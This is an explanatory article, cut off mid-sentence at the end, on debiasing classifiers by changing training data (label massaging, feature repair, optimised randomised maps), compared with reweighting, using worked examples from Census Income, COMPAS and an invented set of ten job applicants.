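# Debiasing by changing the data: altered examples, altered labels and learned fair representations, compared with reweighting

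## How biased training data produces biased classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, using rules it learns from past cases whose categories people have already recorded. These past cases are its training data. Lenders use classifiers to screen loan applications, and courts use them to inform bail and parole decisions. If the training data reflects unequal treatment of women or an ethnic minority, for example, the classifier tends to repeat it.

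Chouldechova and Roth (2018) explain in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that learning techniques are designed to fit the data, so they fit its biases too. They give the example of a court that wants to predict who will commit another crime. The records only show whom the police arrested again, and police arrest more people in the places they patrol more heavily. A model that predicts those records perfectly would therefore reflect patterns of policing as well as crime.

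Two families of remedies work on the training data before the final classifier is trained. One changes the records, and the other keeps them as they are but changes how much weight each one gets.

### Ten job applicants

A small example is enough to show the problem and to define the usual measures of it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used ten invented job applicants, five men and five women:

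| Row | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | + | 98% |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | + | 89% |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | + | 98% |
| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + | 69% |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − | 30% |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − | 2% |
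| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | − | 40% |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | + | 76% |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − | 2% |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | + | 93% |

A plus means that the employer accepted the applicant. The score is the chance of acceptance according to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each column as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. (With ten people the gap proves nothing about the employer. Deal six acceptances at random to ten applicants, and the men come out at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time. The table is for arithmetic.)

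In this example, sex is the *sensitive attribute* $A$, the group membership that decisions should not depend on. The *features* $X$ are ethnicity, degree and job type. The *label* $Y$ is the outcome the classifier learns to predict, with $Y=1$ for acceptance, and $\hat Y$ is the classifier's prediction. A group's *base rate*, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$, is the share of its members whose label is positive, which is 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women.

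*Demographic parity* holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1).$$

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Kamiran and Calders call it "discrimination", both in a dataset's labels and in a classifier's predictions, so their percentages are parity gaps in percentage points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two measures that take the true label into account. *Equal opportunity* holds when people whose label is positive have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group, which is to say that the groups have equal true positive rates. *Equalized odds* adds the same demand for people whose label is negative, so the false positive rates must match as well:

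$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

The scores in the table become predictions once someone picks a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off changes which measures hold.

| Accept from | Men accepted | Women accepted | True positives, men / women | False positives, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 / 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 / 0 of 3 |
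| 50% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 / 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 / 0 of 3 |
| 35% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 / 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 / 1 of 3 |

At 80% the classifier misses half of the accepted women and a quarter of the accepted men, so equal opportunity fails by 25 points. At 35% equal opportunity holds but equalized odds do not, because the woman in row 7 is a false positive and the one rejected man is not.

At the 50% cut-off, the classifier's predictions match all ten labels, so equalized odds hold exactly, but the parity gap is still the full 40 points. If the employer turned down women it should have hired, the classifier will keep turning such women down. Equalized odds cannot detect this because the measure compares predictions with the labels, which may be wrong.

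Demographic parity ignores the labels and has the opposite weakness. Hardt and colleagues point out that an employer could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. When the groups really differ in the outcome, parity also rules out the perfect predictor $\hat Y = Y$. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had already collected cases in which parity holds but individuals are treated plainly unfairly.

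The choice of measure depends largely, but not entirely, on how far one trusts the labels. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, so it guesses from the borrower's ethnicity. Even if the repayment records are accurate and the guess improves predictions, the practice is illegal.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how biased labels affect a classifier trained on Census Income, a dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They changed some high-earning women's labels to "low" in the training data only, then trained a logistic regression and tested it on unaltered records. With no labels changed, the true positive rate was 0.08 higher for men than for women. Changing 20% of the high-earning women's labels raised this gap to 0.21,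 and changing 80% raised it to 0.52. At least on this dataset, wrong labels widened the gap far more than missing records did, since deleting 80% of the women's records without changing any labels raised it only to 0.09.

These classifiers did not have sex among their inputs.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the sex column often fails to fix a classifier that treats women worse, because other columns carry the same information. Kamiran and Calders call this the *redlining effect*, after the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, which excludes an ethnic group without mentioning it. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings", and a single column that reveals group membership is called a *proxy*.

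Among the ten applicants, job type can act as a proxy for sex. All three applicants for education jobs are women, and the employer rejected all three. A classifier trained without the sex column can still learn to reject people who apply for education jobs.

The sex column does affect scores on its own. The applicants in rows 1 and 10 have the same features except sex, but the man scores 98% and the woman 93%. Refitting naive Bayes without that column gives both of them 96%. (The refit adds one to every count, the standard smoothing, which reproduces the original scores to within a point when the sex column is included.) Dropping the column also raises the score of the woman in row 7 from 40% to 54%, above the 50% cut-off, so three of the five women now pass and the parity gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. The rest of the gap remains because the women in rows 6 and 9 still score about 4%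 based on their ethnicity, degree and job type.

Kamiran and Calders ran the same comparison on real data. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts people by a sequence of questions about their features, on unaltered records with and without the sensitive attribute. They used ten-fold cross-validation: split the data into ten parts, train on nine, predict the tenth, and rotate until every record has a prediction. The parity gaps were:

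| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap with it | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | Sex | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Dutch census of 2001 | Sex | 34.91% | 17.92% |
| Communities and Crimes | Share of Black residents | 40.14% | 38.07% |

The deletion did not reduce the gap on Census Income. On the Dutch data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a prestigious occupation, it halved the gap to almost 18 points.

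The Census Income result has a fairly clear cause. One column records each person's relationship to the head of the household, and this often reveals their sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a legal and technical study of proxies, counts 19,715 men and one woman with the value "Husband", and 2,328 women and three men with the value "Wife". "Husband" alone therefore identifies about 60% of the men in the dataset. Marriage is also correlated with income. According to figures from Ceccon and colleagues, 45% of married people have the high-income label, against 7% of the rest. A decision tree is therefore likely to split on relationship early, after which the sex column adds little information.

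Averages over a whole column can hide a proxy like this. The mutual information between relationship and sex, a measure of how much one column reveals about the other, is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for a column's most revealing value. On the same data, this test flags "Husband" as a proxy for men and "Wife" as a proxy for women.

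The Dutch data differ in a way that probably explains the halving. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) fitted a Bayesian network, a graph of which columns depend directly on which others, and found that occupation depends directly on sex as well as on education and economic status. If so, the other columns only partly substitute for sex, and deleting the sex column takes information away from the tree.

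The harm done by biased labels also depends on how strong the proxies for the sensitive attribute are. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns and scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Census Income, the AUC was 0.93 for sex. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it was only 0.69 for race, and even reversing every positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly increase the equal-opportunity gap. A classifier that cannot tell the groups apart cannot apply the bias to only one of them. On several of the datasets with weak proxies, the true positive rate also fell for the advantaged group, which kept the gap small but is not a good outcome.

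Another option is to delete the proxies as well. When Kamiran and Calders removed the columns most correlated with sex one after another, accuracy fell along with the gap. Nearly all of their combinations of data preprocessing and learner achieved a better trade-off between the two than this baseline. Dropping a single column can have a small effect. When Sharma removed education from a model of Californian incomes, because low attainment pointed to one ethnic group, the model's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887. But the losses add up when there are many proxies, and ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all be proxies.

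Much of the evidence in this field comes from the Census Income dataset, which many papers call Adult, and this reliance is a weakness. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) note in *Retiring Adult* that the dataset comes from a 1994 US survey, that hundreds of papers have used it, and that its quirks limit how far results generalize to other settings.

### Where to intervene, and what to change

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, follow the common practice of sorting remedies by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure (for example, by adding a penalty for unequal predictions to the quantity the learner minimises), and post-processing adjusts the finished classifier's outputs.

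The ten applicants illustrate the last of these. A rule that accepts men with scores of at least 80% and women with scores of at least 35% accepts three of the five in each group. But whoever applies the rule must know each applicant's sex and treat men and women differently because of it. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this, since a decision-maker may be legally accountable for it. Pre-processing the training data requires the sensitive attribute only during preparation and training. It also leaves the learner unchanged, so it suits a *black-box learner*, a training procedure used as it is, without access to its internals. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found 123 publications on pre-processing.

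Within pre-processing there is a further division, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) also draws: some methods modify values in the data, and others modify how much each record contributes to the loss, the total error that training minimises. It helps to picture a dataset of $n$ records as $n$ points, each carrying a probability mass of $1/n$. Training then looks for the classifier $f$ that minimises

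$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w_i = \tfrac{1}{n},$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one record. A *data-altering method* moves the points. It replaces $y_i$ with a different label, or $x_i$ with different features or with a new encoding of the person, and leaves the masses equal. *Reweighting* keeps every $x_i$ and $y_i$ and changes the masses $w_i$.

Each row in the table of applicants has mass 0.1, so accepted men have a total mass of 0.4 and accepted women 0.2. Changing one accepted man's label to negative and one rejected woman's to positive brings both totals to 0.3. Reweighting can reach the same totals by giving accepted women and rejected men more weight and everyone else less. Both corrected datasets then have the same mass for each combination of sex and outcome. However, flipping labels gives two applicants outcomes they never received, while reweighting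 counts the only rejected man, in row 5, twice to make up for the rejected men missing from the data.

Reweighting can also only change how much each existing record counts. If the employer had rejected all five women, no weighting could raise the women's base rate above zero, but flipping one of their labels would.

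## Changing the labels

If the recorded outcomes are biased, the most direct remedy is to change them. *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009) introduced a procedure for this called *massaging*. It flips some labels from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group, and the same number from positive to negative in the advantaged group, until both groups have the same base rate. The total number of positive labels stays the same, which suits a bank with a fixed number of loans to give.

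### Massaging, step by step

1. Train a *ranker* on the original data. This can be any classifier that scores how likely each person is to have a positive label.
2. List the rejected members of the disadvantaged group, highest score first.
3. List the accepted members of the advantaged group, lowest score first.
4. Work out $M$, the number of pairs to flip.
5. Make the top $M$ labels on the first list positive and the top $M$ on the second list negative.
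6. Train the final classifier on the altered data. It need not be the same kind of model as the ranker.

To find $M$, suppose that $p_0$ of the $n_0$ women and $p_1$ of the $n_1$ men have positive labels, with $n = n_0 + n_1$. After flipping $M$ pairs, the gap is

$$\frac{p_1 - M}{n_1} - \frac{p_0 + M}{n_0} = \text{gap} - M\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right) = \text{gap} - M\,\frac{n}{n_0 n_1}.$$

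Setting this to zero gives

$$M = \text{gap} \times \frac{n_0 \, n_1}{n}.$$

If $M$ is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a very small gap in the other direction.

For the ten job applicants, $M = 0.4 \times 5 \times 5 / 10 = 1$, so one label changes in each group. Among the rejected women, row 7 has the highest score at 40%, and rows 6 and 9 both scored 2%. Among the accepted men, row 4 has the lowest score at 69%, followed by row 2 at 89% and rows 1 and 3 at 98%. Changing row 7 to an acceptance and row 4 to a rejection makes both base rates 3/5.

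Real datasets need many more flips. Census Income has 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points, so $M$ is about 2,100 and massaging the whole dataset would change about 4,200 labels, or 8.6% of them. No method that keeps the number of positive labels fixed can close the gap with fewer changes. Without that condition, promoting about 3,150 women and demoting nobody would close the gap, but the data would then contain many more high earners than the original.

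In the small example, the two flips also widen the gap between the ethnic groups from 58 points to 100, with every native applicant accepted and every non-native applicant rejected. This is partly chance in a table of ten rows, but the procedure does nothing to prevent it, because $M$ and the two lists depend only on sex and the ranker's scores. Kamiran and Calders leave the case of several sensitive attributes to future work.

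### Why the borderline cases

Kamiran and Calders flip the labels of the cases nearest the decision boundary because they expect this to reduce accuracy least. A second reason comes from the model of discrimination in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011). In this model, a decision-maker gives each candidate an unbiased score $r$, adds a fixed amount $b$ for a man or subtracts it for a woman, and accepts everyone whose adjusted score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 70 and $b$ is 5, a woman with 72 is rejected and a man with 67 is accepted, but a woman with 90 is still accepted. The wrong labels would therefore all lie close to the threshold, so that is where to look for them.

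The ranker learns from the biased labels, so its scores are biased too. This does no harm if the bias lowers every woman's score equally, because their order stays the same, but it matters if the employer was harsher on some women than on others. The women in rows 6 and 9 score 2% largely because the employer rejected everyone who applied for an education job. If the reason was prejudice against women in those jobs, the women it hurt most are at the bottom of the list, and massaging changes their labels last.

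Even where the model holds, massaging corrects group totals but can leave individual labels wrong. Without the sex column, naive Bayes gives the man in row 4 the same score as the woman in row 7. If they were equally qualified, the employer should have accepted both or rejected both, so one of their labels was wrong. Massaging swaps the labels, which still leaves one of them wrong.

A different ranker can produce different lists. Kamiran and Calders tried both naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour ranker, which scores a person by the labels of the seven most similar records. They also describe a related method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, who look for people whose neighbours in the other group fared much better and keep relabelling until the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think the resulting dataset is probably easier to defend in court, but they doubt whether it is suitable for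 training a discrimination-free classifier.

### How strongly the final classifier reacts

Flipped labels help only if they change the final classifier's predictions. Kamiran and Calders tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts by a vote among the $k$ most similar training records. With $k=1$, a single flipped label changes the prediction for everyone closest to that record, but with $k=19$ the other eighteen neighbours can outvote it. As they raised $k$ from 1 to 19, accuracy rose by one or two points and so did the parity gap, although it stayed below 4 points. They therefore recommend a noise-sensitive learner, such as a decision tree, when a small gap matters more than accuracy, and a more stable one, such as naive Bayes, when accuracy matters more.

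Neural networks can be sensitive to a handful of labels. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, looked for the few training labels whose reversal would change the prediction for one particular person. They borrowed part of their search rule from linear regression, where the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels,

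$$\hat y = \sum_i z_i \, y_i,$$

and the weights $z_i$ depend only on the features. They ranked the labels by the size of $z_i$, combined this with a measure of how similarly the network responds to each training record and to the person in question, flipped the top labels and retrained. Across more than 1,100 test cases from seven fairness datasets, the method needed to change only a small subset of the labels when it succeeded, and it succeeded for some people far from the decision boundary as well as for some near it. Massaging chooses labels by score and ignores this kind of influence, so it can also change the outcome of people whom nobody meant to affect.

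Careless label flipping can make a model worse for both groups. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports an attempt to even out a network's accuracy across groups by flipping labels at random within one group. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, flipping 1% of the women's labels during training cut the AUC from 0.816 to 0.700 for men and from 0.781 to 0.725 for women. The drop was larger for men, even though only the women's labels were flipped.

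### When a legitimate attribute explains part of the gap

Massaging removes the whole gap, which is too much if part of it has an acceptable explanation. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants for graduate study and 35% of female applicants. But women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and within departments there was a small bias in favour of women. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore split the gap into an explainable part and a bad part, and remove only the bad part.

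Their example is an invented university with two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex:

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Rate without bias | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Labels to flip | 40 up | 10 down | 10 up | 40 down |

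Overall, the university accepted 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. To estimate the rate without bias in programme $e_i$, Žliobaitė and colleagues average the men's and women's rates:

$$P^*(+\mid e_i) = \frac{P(+\mid e_i, m) + P(+\mid e_i, f)}{2}.$$

The explainable part of the gap is the difference that would remain if everyone faced these rates:

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i \big(P(e_i \mid m) - P(e_i \mid f)\big)\, P^*(+\mid e_i).$$

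Here that is 36% for men minus 24% for women, or 12 points. The other 10 points are bad discrimination.

The simple average ignores how many men and women applied. This makes it a better choice than each programme's actual acceptance rate, which is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the bias against them has already lowered medicine's rate. Using the actual rates would count 15.6 points of the gap as explained and leave some of the discrimination by sex in place as discrimination by programme.

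*Local massaging* then runs the procedure separately within each programme, with its own ranker, until men and women both reach the unbiased acceptance rate. In the example it flips 100 labels. Ordinary massaging would flip 220 and accept 30% of each sex, which favours women once the programmes they applied to are taken into account.

Žliobaitė and colleagues saw the same overshoot on Census Income. When they treated marital status as a legitimate explanation, a decision tree trained on data altered by ordinary massaging discriminated against men. Local massaging brought the unexplained discrimination close to zero for almost every explanatory attribute they tried, and accuracy fell by 5% at most. Local massaging did less well on the Dutch census, where few columns are strongly related to sex.

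The result depends heavily on who chooses the explanatory attribute. The relationship column explains a large part of the income gap in Census Income, but its values include "Husband" and "Wife", so accepting it as an explanation comes close to accepting sex as one. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave this choice to lawyers and domain experts. They also assume that the historical discrimination was direct, with decision-makers using sex itself. If employers steer women into shorter hours and then pay less for shorter hours, the method counts the resulting pay gap as explained.

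### Other rules for choosing labels

Later methods keep the idea of relabelling but differ in how they decide which labels are wrong, and in how many they change.

*FAIRLABEL* (2023) trains a model on the majority group alone, applies it to the minority, and flips every rejection that the model would have accepted. It sets no target for the gap between the groups. A second version does the reverse, to find undeserved acceptances in the majority. The method leaves differences in qualifications alone, but it only works if the same features indicate merit equally well in both groups. *iFlipper* (2022) compares individuals instead. It counts a violation when similar people have different labels, and looks for the fewest flips that keep total violations within a set limit. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast on large datasets, so iFlipper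 uses an approximation with a guarantee on how close it comes.

Where the aim is still parity, one can drop the ranker and flip at random. In Zeng, Ward and Cheng (2024), in *FairRR*, the method borrows randomized response, a survey technique in which people give a false answer with a known probability to protect their privacy. Random flips shift a classifier's cut-off in a predictable way. Suppose that a man's chance of a positive label is $\eta$ and that someone flips 20% of the men's positive labels. His chance is now $0.8\eta$, so an ideal classifier, which accepts anyone whose chance is above one half, will accept him only if $\eta > 0.625$. Flipping 20% of the women's negative labels raises a woman's chance to $0.2 + 0.8\eta$, and the classifier accepts her if $\eta > 0.375$. For parity, the best flipping probability in group $a$ is

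$$\frac{t}{t + P(A=a)},$$

where $t$ is a single number, which Zeng and colleagues find by repeatedly retraining a classifier until the gap reaches the level they want.

They tested this on Census Income with logistic regression, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. The parity gap fell from 0.188 to 0.007, and accuracy fell from 0.841 to 0.820. When they set a target gap of 0.08, the measured gap was 0.081. Kamiran and Calders's method doesn't let the user choose a target gap. But the theory applies to a classifier that takes the sensitive attribute as an input, and the result is a different cut-off for each sex, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

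Other methods treat biased labels as errors to detect. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) adapts a general method for correcting noisy labels to ignore the sensitive attribute and choose corrections that balance the classes across groups. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) scores each record by how unsure a classifier is about it, how much its label disagrees with those of similar records, and how much flipping it would help parity. The last term is the same for everyone who shares a group and a label, so it doesn't help choose which of them to relabel. The number of flips depends on how far each group's base rate is from the overall rate, with a tolerance of 5%.

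Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC and Fair-OBNC on fraud detection in bank-account applications, after corrupting some labels of applicants aged 50 and over. With 5% of those labels corrupted, the AUC was 0.874 for GFLC and 0.813 for Fair-OBNC. With 20% corrupted, it was 0.799 for GFLC and 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. The comparison somewhat favors GFLC, because its score comes from one fixed configuration, while Fair-OBNC's is an average over 50 random ones.

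*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how strongly each training record contributed to the classifier's errors on test cases and flags the most influential records. The method needs a test set with trustworthy labels, which is often unavailable.

When several people label each record, some bias can be caught earlier, as their votes are combined. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a majority vote can increase a bias that the annotators share. If 25 independent annotators each give a positive label to 55% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 10 points for each annotator but nearly 40 for the majority vote. A large enough crowd of mostly competent annotators does converge on the true labels, but those may also have a gap between the groups. Singer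 and colleagues therefore require stronger evidence for a positive label in one group than in the other, and choose the two thresholds to lose as little accuracy as possible for a given gap.

### What relabelling leaves in place

None of these methods changes the features, so the proxies for sex are as strong as before, and equal base rates in the training labels do not guarantee equal predictions. The altered data for the ten applicants still has one acceptance among the three applicants for education jobs, all of them women, and five among the seven applicants for other jobs.

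Relabelling also corrects only one outcome. Someone who uses the relabelled Census Income data to predict occupation instead of income still trains on the original occupations, with whatever bias they contain.

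## Changing the features

Relabelling leaves the proxies for sex in the data. The alternative is to change the features themselves, by deleting columns or altering their values.

### Deleting columns

*Suppression* means deleting the sensitive attribute and the columns most closely related to it. It is easy to do, and the classifier's user doesn't need to know a new applicant's sex. But few columns carry information about sex alone. Among the ten job applicants, job type is a proxy for sex, but it also helps predict which men were accepted. The employer accepted all three men who applied for board jobs and only one of the two who applied for healthcare jobs. Deleting the column loses this information too, which is why accuracy fell as Kamiran and Calders removed more columns.

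Suppression can also hide the problem, as Calmon, Wei and colleagues point out in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). Someone who receives the data without the sex column can't calculate the gap.

### Repairing a column

Removing only the difference between the groups from a column wastes less information than dropping the column. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way to do this, now usually called the *disparate impact remover*. Disparate impact is the US legal term for a selection process that looks neutral but has very different results for different groups. As a rule of thumb, regulators want the disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. The employer in the ten-applicant example accepted women at half the rate of men, so it fails this test.

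The method relies on a link between the parity gap and guessing people's sex. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of men and 40% of women. Someone who sees only its decisions could guess "man" for every acceptance and "woman" for every rejection. These guesses are wrong for 20% of the men and 40% of the women, an average of 30%, which is the *balanced error rate* (BER). For any classifier,

$$\text{parity gap} = 1 - 2 \times \text{BER}.$$

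If nobody can guess sex from the features better than by tossing a coin, the BER is always one half, and no classifier that uses only those features can have a parity gap. The repair therefore tries to make sex unpredictable. It replaces each value $x$ of a person in group $a$ with

$$\bar x = F_*^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big), \qquad F_*^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_a F_a^{-1}(u).$$

Here $F_a(x)$ is the person's rank within their own group, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $F_a^{-1}(u)$ is the value at rank $u$ in group $a$. Each person keeps their rank but takes the value at that rank in a common distribution. With two groups, the common value at each rank is halfway between the two groups' values. Using the median keeps the total movement as small as possible.

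Suppose that four men and four women take a test:

| Rank in group | Men | Women | Full repair, both | Half repair, men | Half repair, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 56 | 68 | 74 | 62 |
| 3 | 66 | 50 | 58 | 62 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 42 | 46 | 48 | 44 |

With a cut-off of 60, three men and one woman pass on the original scores, and two of each pass on the fully repaired scores. The repair keeps the order within each group but changes the order between the groups. The woman who had 56 now has 68, and the man who had 66 now has 58.

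The last two columns show a partial repair, which moves each value only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way:

$$\bar x_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\, F_*^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ three men and two women pass, so the gap is 25 points, down from 50.

The repair needs the sex of every new person, because it depends on their rank within their own group. If a woman and a man both scored 50, the repair changes her score to 58 and his to 46. The cut-off of 60 on the repaired scores then accepts men who originally scored at least 80 and women who scored at least 56, which is close to the separate cut-offs that Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid. Feldman and colleagues note that the groups need not be defined by the sensitive attribute. Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class to its state university, and since a pupil's school is correlated with race, ranking within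 schools partly evens out racial differences without using race.

The classifier must not take the sex column as input. The repair leaves the labels unchanged and is reversible within each group, so a classifier given each person's sex could undo it.

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on Census Income, on a German credit dataset and on the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. Before the repair, the classifiers failed the 80% rule on all three datasets, even though they did not use the sensitive attribute. The repair could bring all three above the threshold. They measured usefulness as one minus the BER in predicting the label, so 50% is no better than guessing. Full repair lowered usefulness from about 74% to 72% on Census Income, but from about 72% to 50% on the German data, where the groups were people below and above the age of 25. They suspect that the difference comes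 from the datasets themselves. Some partial repairs overshot, giving the disadvantaged group the higher acceptance rate.

The repair works only on values that have an order. Feldman and colleagues deleted all columns with unordered categories before they started. On Census Income, these must include the relationship column, which has the values "Husband" and "Wife". The strongest proxy for sex was therefore gone before the repair began, and the small loss of 2 points doesn't include the loss from deleting it.

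Repairing Census Income for race and sex together, with each combination treated as a group, caused a loss close to the larger of the losses from repairing for either attribute alone. This probably depends on the size of the dataset, since every combination needs enough people to rank.

### Combinations of columns

The repair handles one column at a time, and so does the proof that it makes sex unpredictable. Group membership can still show in how the columns go together. Suppose that four men and four women take two tests, each scored from 1 to 4:

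| | Scores on the two tests | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Men | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Women | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

On each test, both groups have one person at every score, so the repair changes nothing. But anyone who sees both scores can tell the men from the women. An employer who adds the two scores and accepts totals of 6 or more takes two men and no women.

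Closing this loophole means changing all the columns together. One way is to train an encoder by gradient descent, which the next section covers. An older way is to specify the properties the altered data should have and use a solver to find the changes.

### Choosing the changes by optimisation

Calmon and colleagues look for a randomised map. For every combination of group, features and label, the map is a list of probabilities of turning that record into each possible new record $(\tilde X, \tilde Y)$. So a record might stay as it is with probability 0.8 and take a different label with probability 0.2. They choose the probabilities by solving

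$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \quad & \Delta\big(p_{\tilde X,\tilde Y},\; p_{X,Y}\big) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \left|\frac{P(\tilde Y=y \mid A=a)}{P_T(y)} - 1\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y, \\
& \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big((x,y),(\tilde X,\tilde Y)\big) \mid A=a, X=x, Y=y\big] \le c \quad \text{for every } (a,x,y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The method minimises $\Delta$, the distance between the altered data and the original, so that a model learns roughly the same things from both. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps every group's rate of positive labels close to a target rate $P_T$. Each change has a penalty $\delta$, and the average penalty for each kind of person must stay within $c$.

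Without the limit on individual changes, one could trivially solve the problem by replacing everyone's record with that of a person drawn at random from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and the groups would have equal rates, but each record would be unrelated to the person it was assigned to.

The problem is convex if $\Delta$ is convex in the altered distribution, as the usual distances between distributions are, and if the fairness measure meets a slightly weaker condition, as the ratio above does. The limit on individual changes is always linear, so it adds no further condition. In a convex problem, any solution that no nearby solution improves on is the best overall, and standard solvers can find it. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) proves that a related problem is also convex, and shows that for one measure of discrimination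 it becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

The optimization problem is no longer convex if the final classifier isn't allowed to use the sensitive attribute $A$. The altered label must then depend on $A$ only through the altered features, so the solver has to choose two sets of probabilities that are multiplied together. Calmon and colleagues suggest either fixing one set in advance, which may leave no solution, or improving the two sets in turn, which may not reach the best solution.

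They applied the method to about 5,000 records from COMPAS, with the defendants grouped by race and sex. The label is whether the person re-offended, so here a positive label is the bad outcome. They kept three features: age band, severity of the charge and number of previous crimes. The penalties in effect ruled out changing anyone's label to "re-offended" or moving anyone by more than one band of age or previous crimes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the re-offending rates became:

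| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

To achieve this, the map removed about a third of the recorded re-offences for Black men. This may be a correction if heavier policing produced those records, but otherwise it is a falsification. Calmon and colleagues take no position on which it is. As a side effect, the re-offending rate rose among middle-aged white men with one to three previous crimes, because the map had moved some younger re-offenders into their age band.

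With a tighter limit on individual changes, no solution existed for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.2. A user who wants a small gap may therefore have to accept larger changes to people's records.

The size of the map is a more basic limitation. Three features with 18 combinations, two labels and four groups make 144 kinds of record. Each has 36 possible replacements, so the map has 5,184 probabilities. Every additional feature with three values multiplies that number by nine. For Census Income, Calmon and colleagues used only age and education. They also measured only the altered data, and left the accuracy and fairness of classifiers trained on it to future work.

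This method also needs the sensitive attribute $A$ of every new person, even if the classifier is not given $A$, because each new record has to go through the map before it is classified. The map is random, so it can turn two people's identical records into different ones.

### Tailoring the changes to one task

If the features reveal nothing about sex, no classifier that uses only those features can make predictions that depend on sex. This guarantee covers many classifiers that nobody will train, and Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that requiring it reduces accuracy more than necessary. They measure dependence by the *maximal correlation* $\rho$, the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of the other. It is 0 for independent variables. A classifier's predictions are a function of the features, so they cannot depend on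 sex more strongly than the features do, and they often depend on it much less. In the example with two tests, the scores together reveal everyone's sex, but a classifier that used only the first test would have no parity gap.

Sohn and colleagues therefore penalise only the dependence between the predictions and $A$. They look for a map $G$ from original to altered records that minimises

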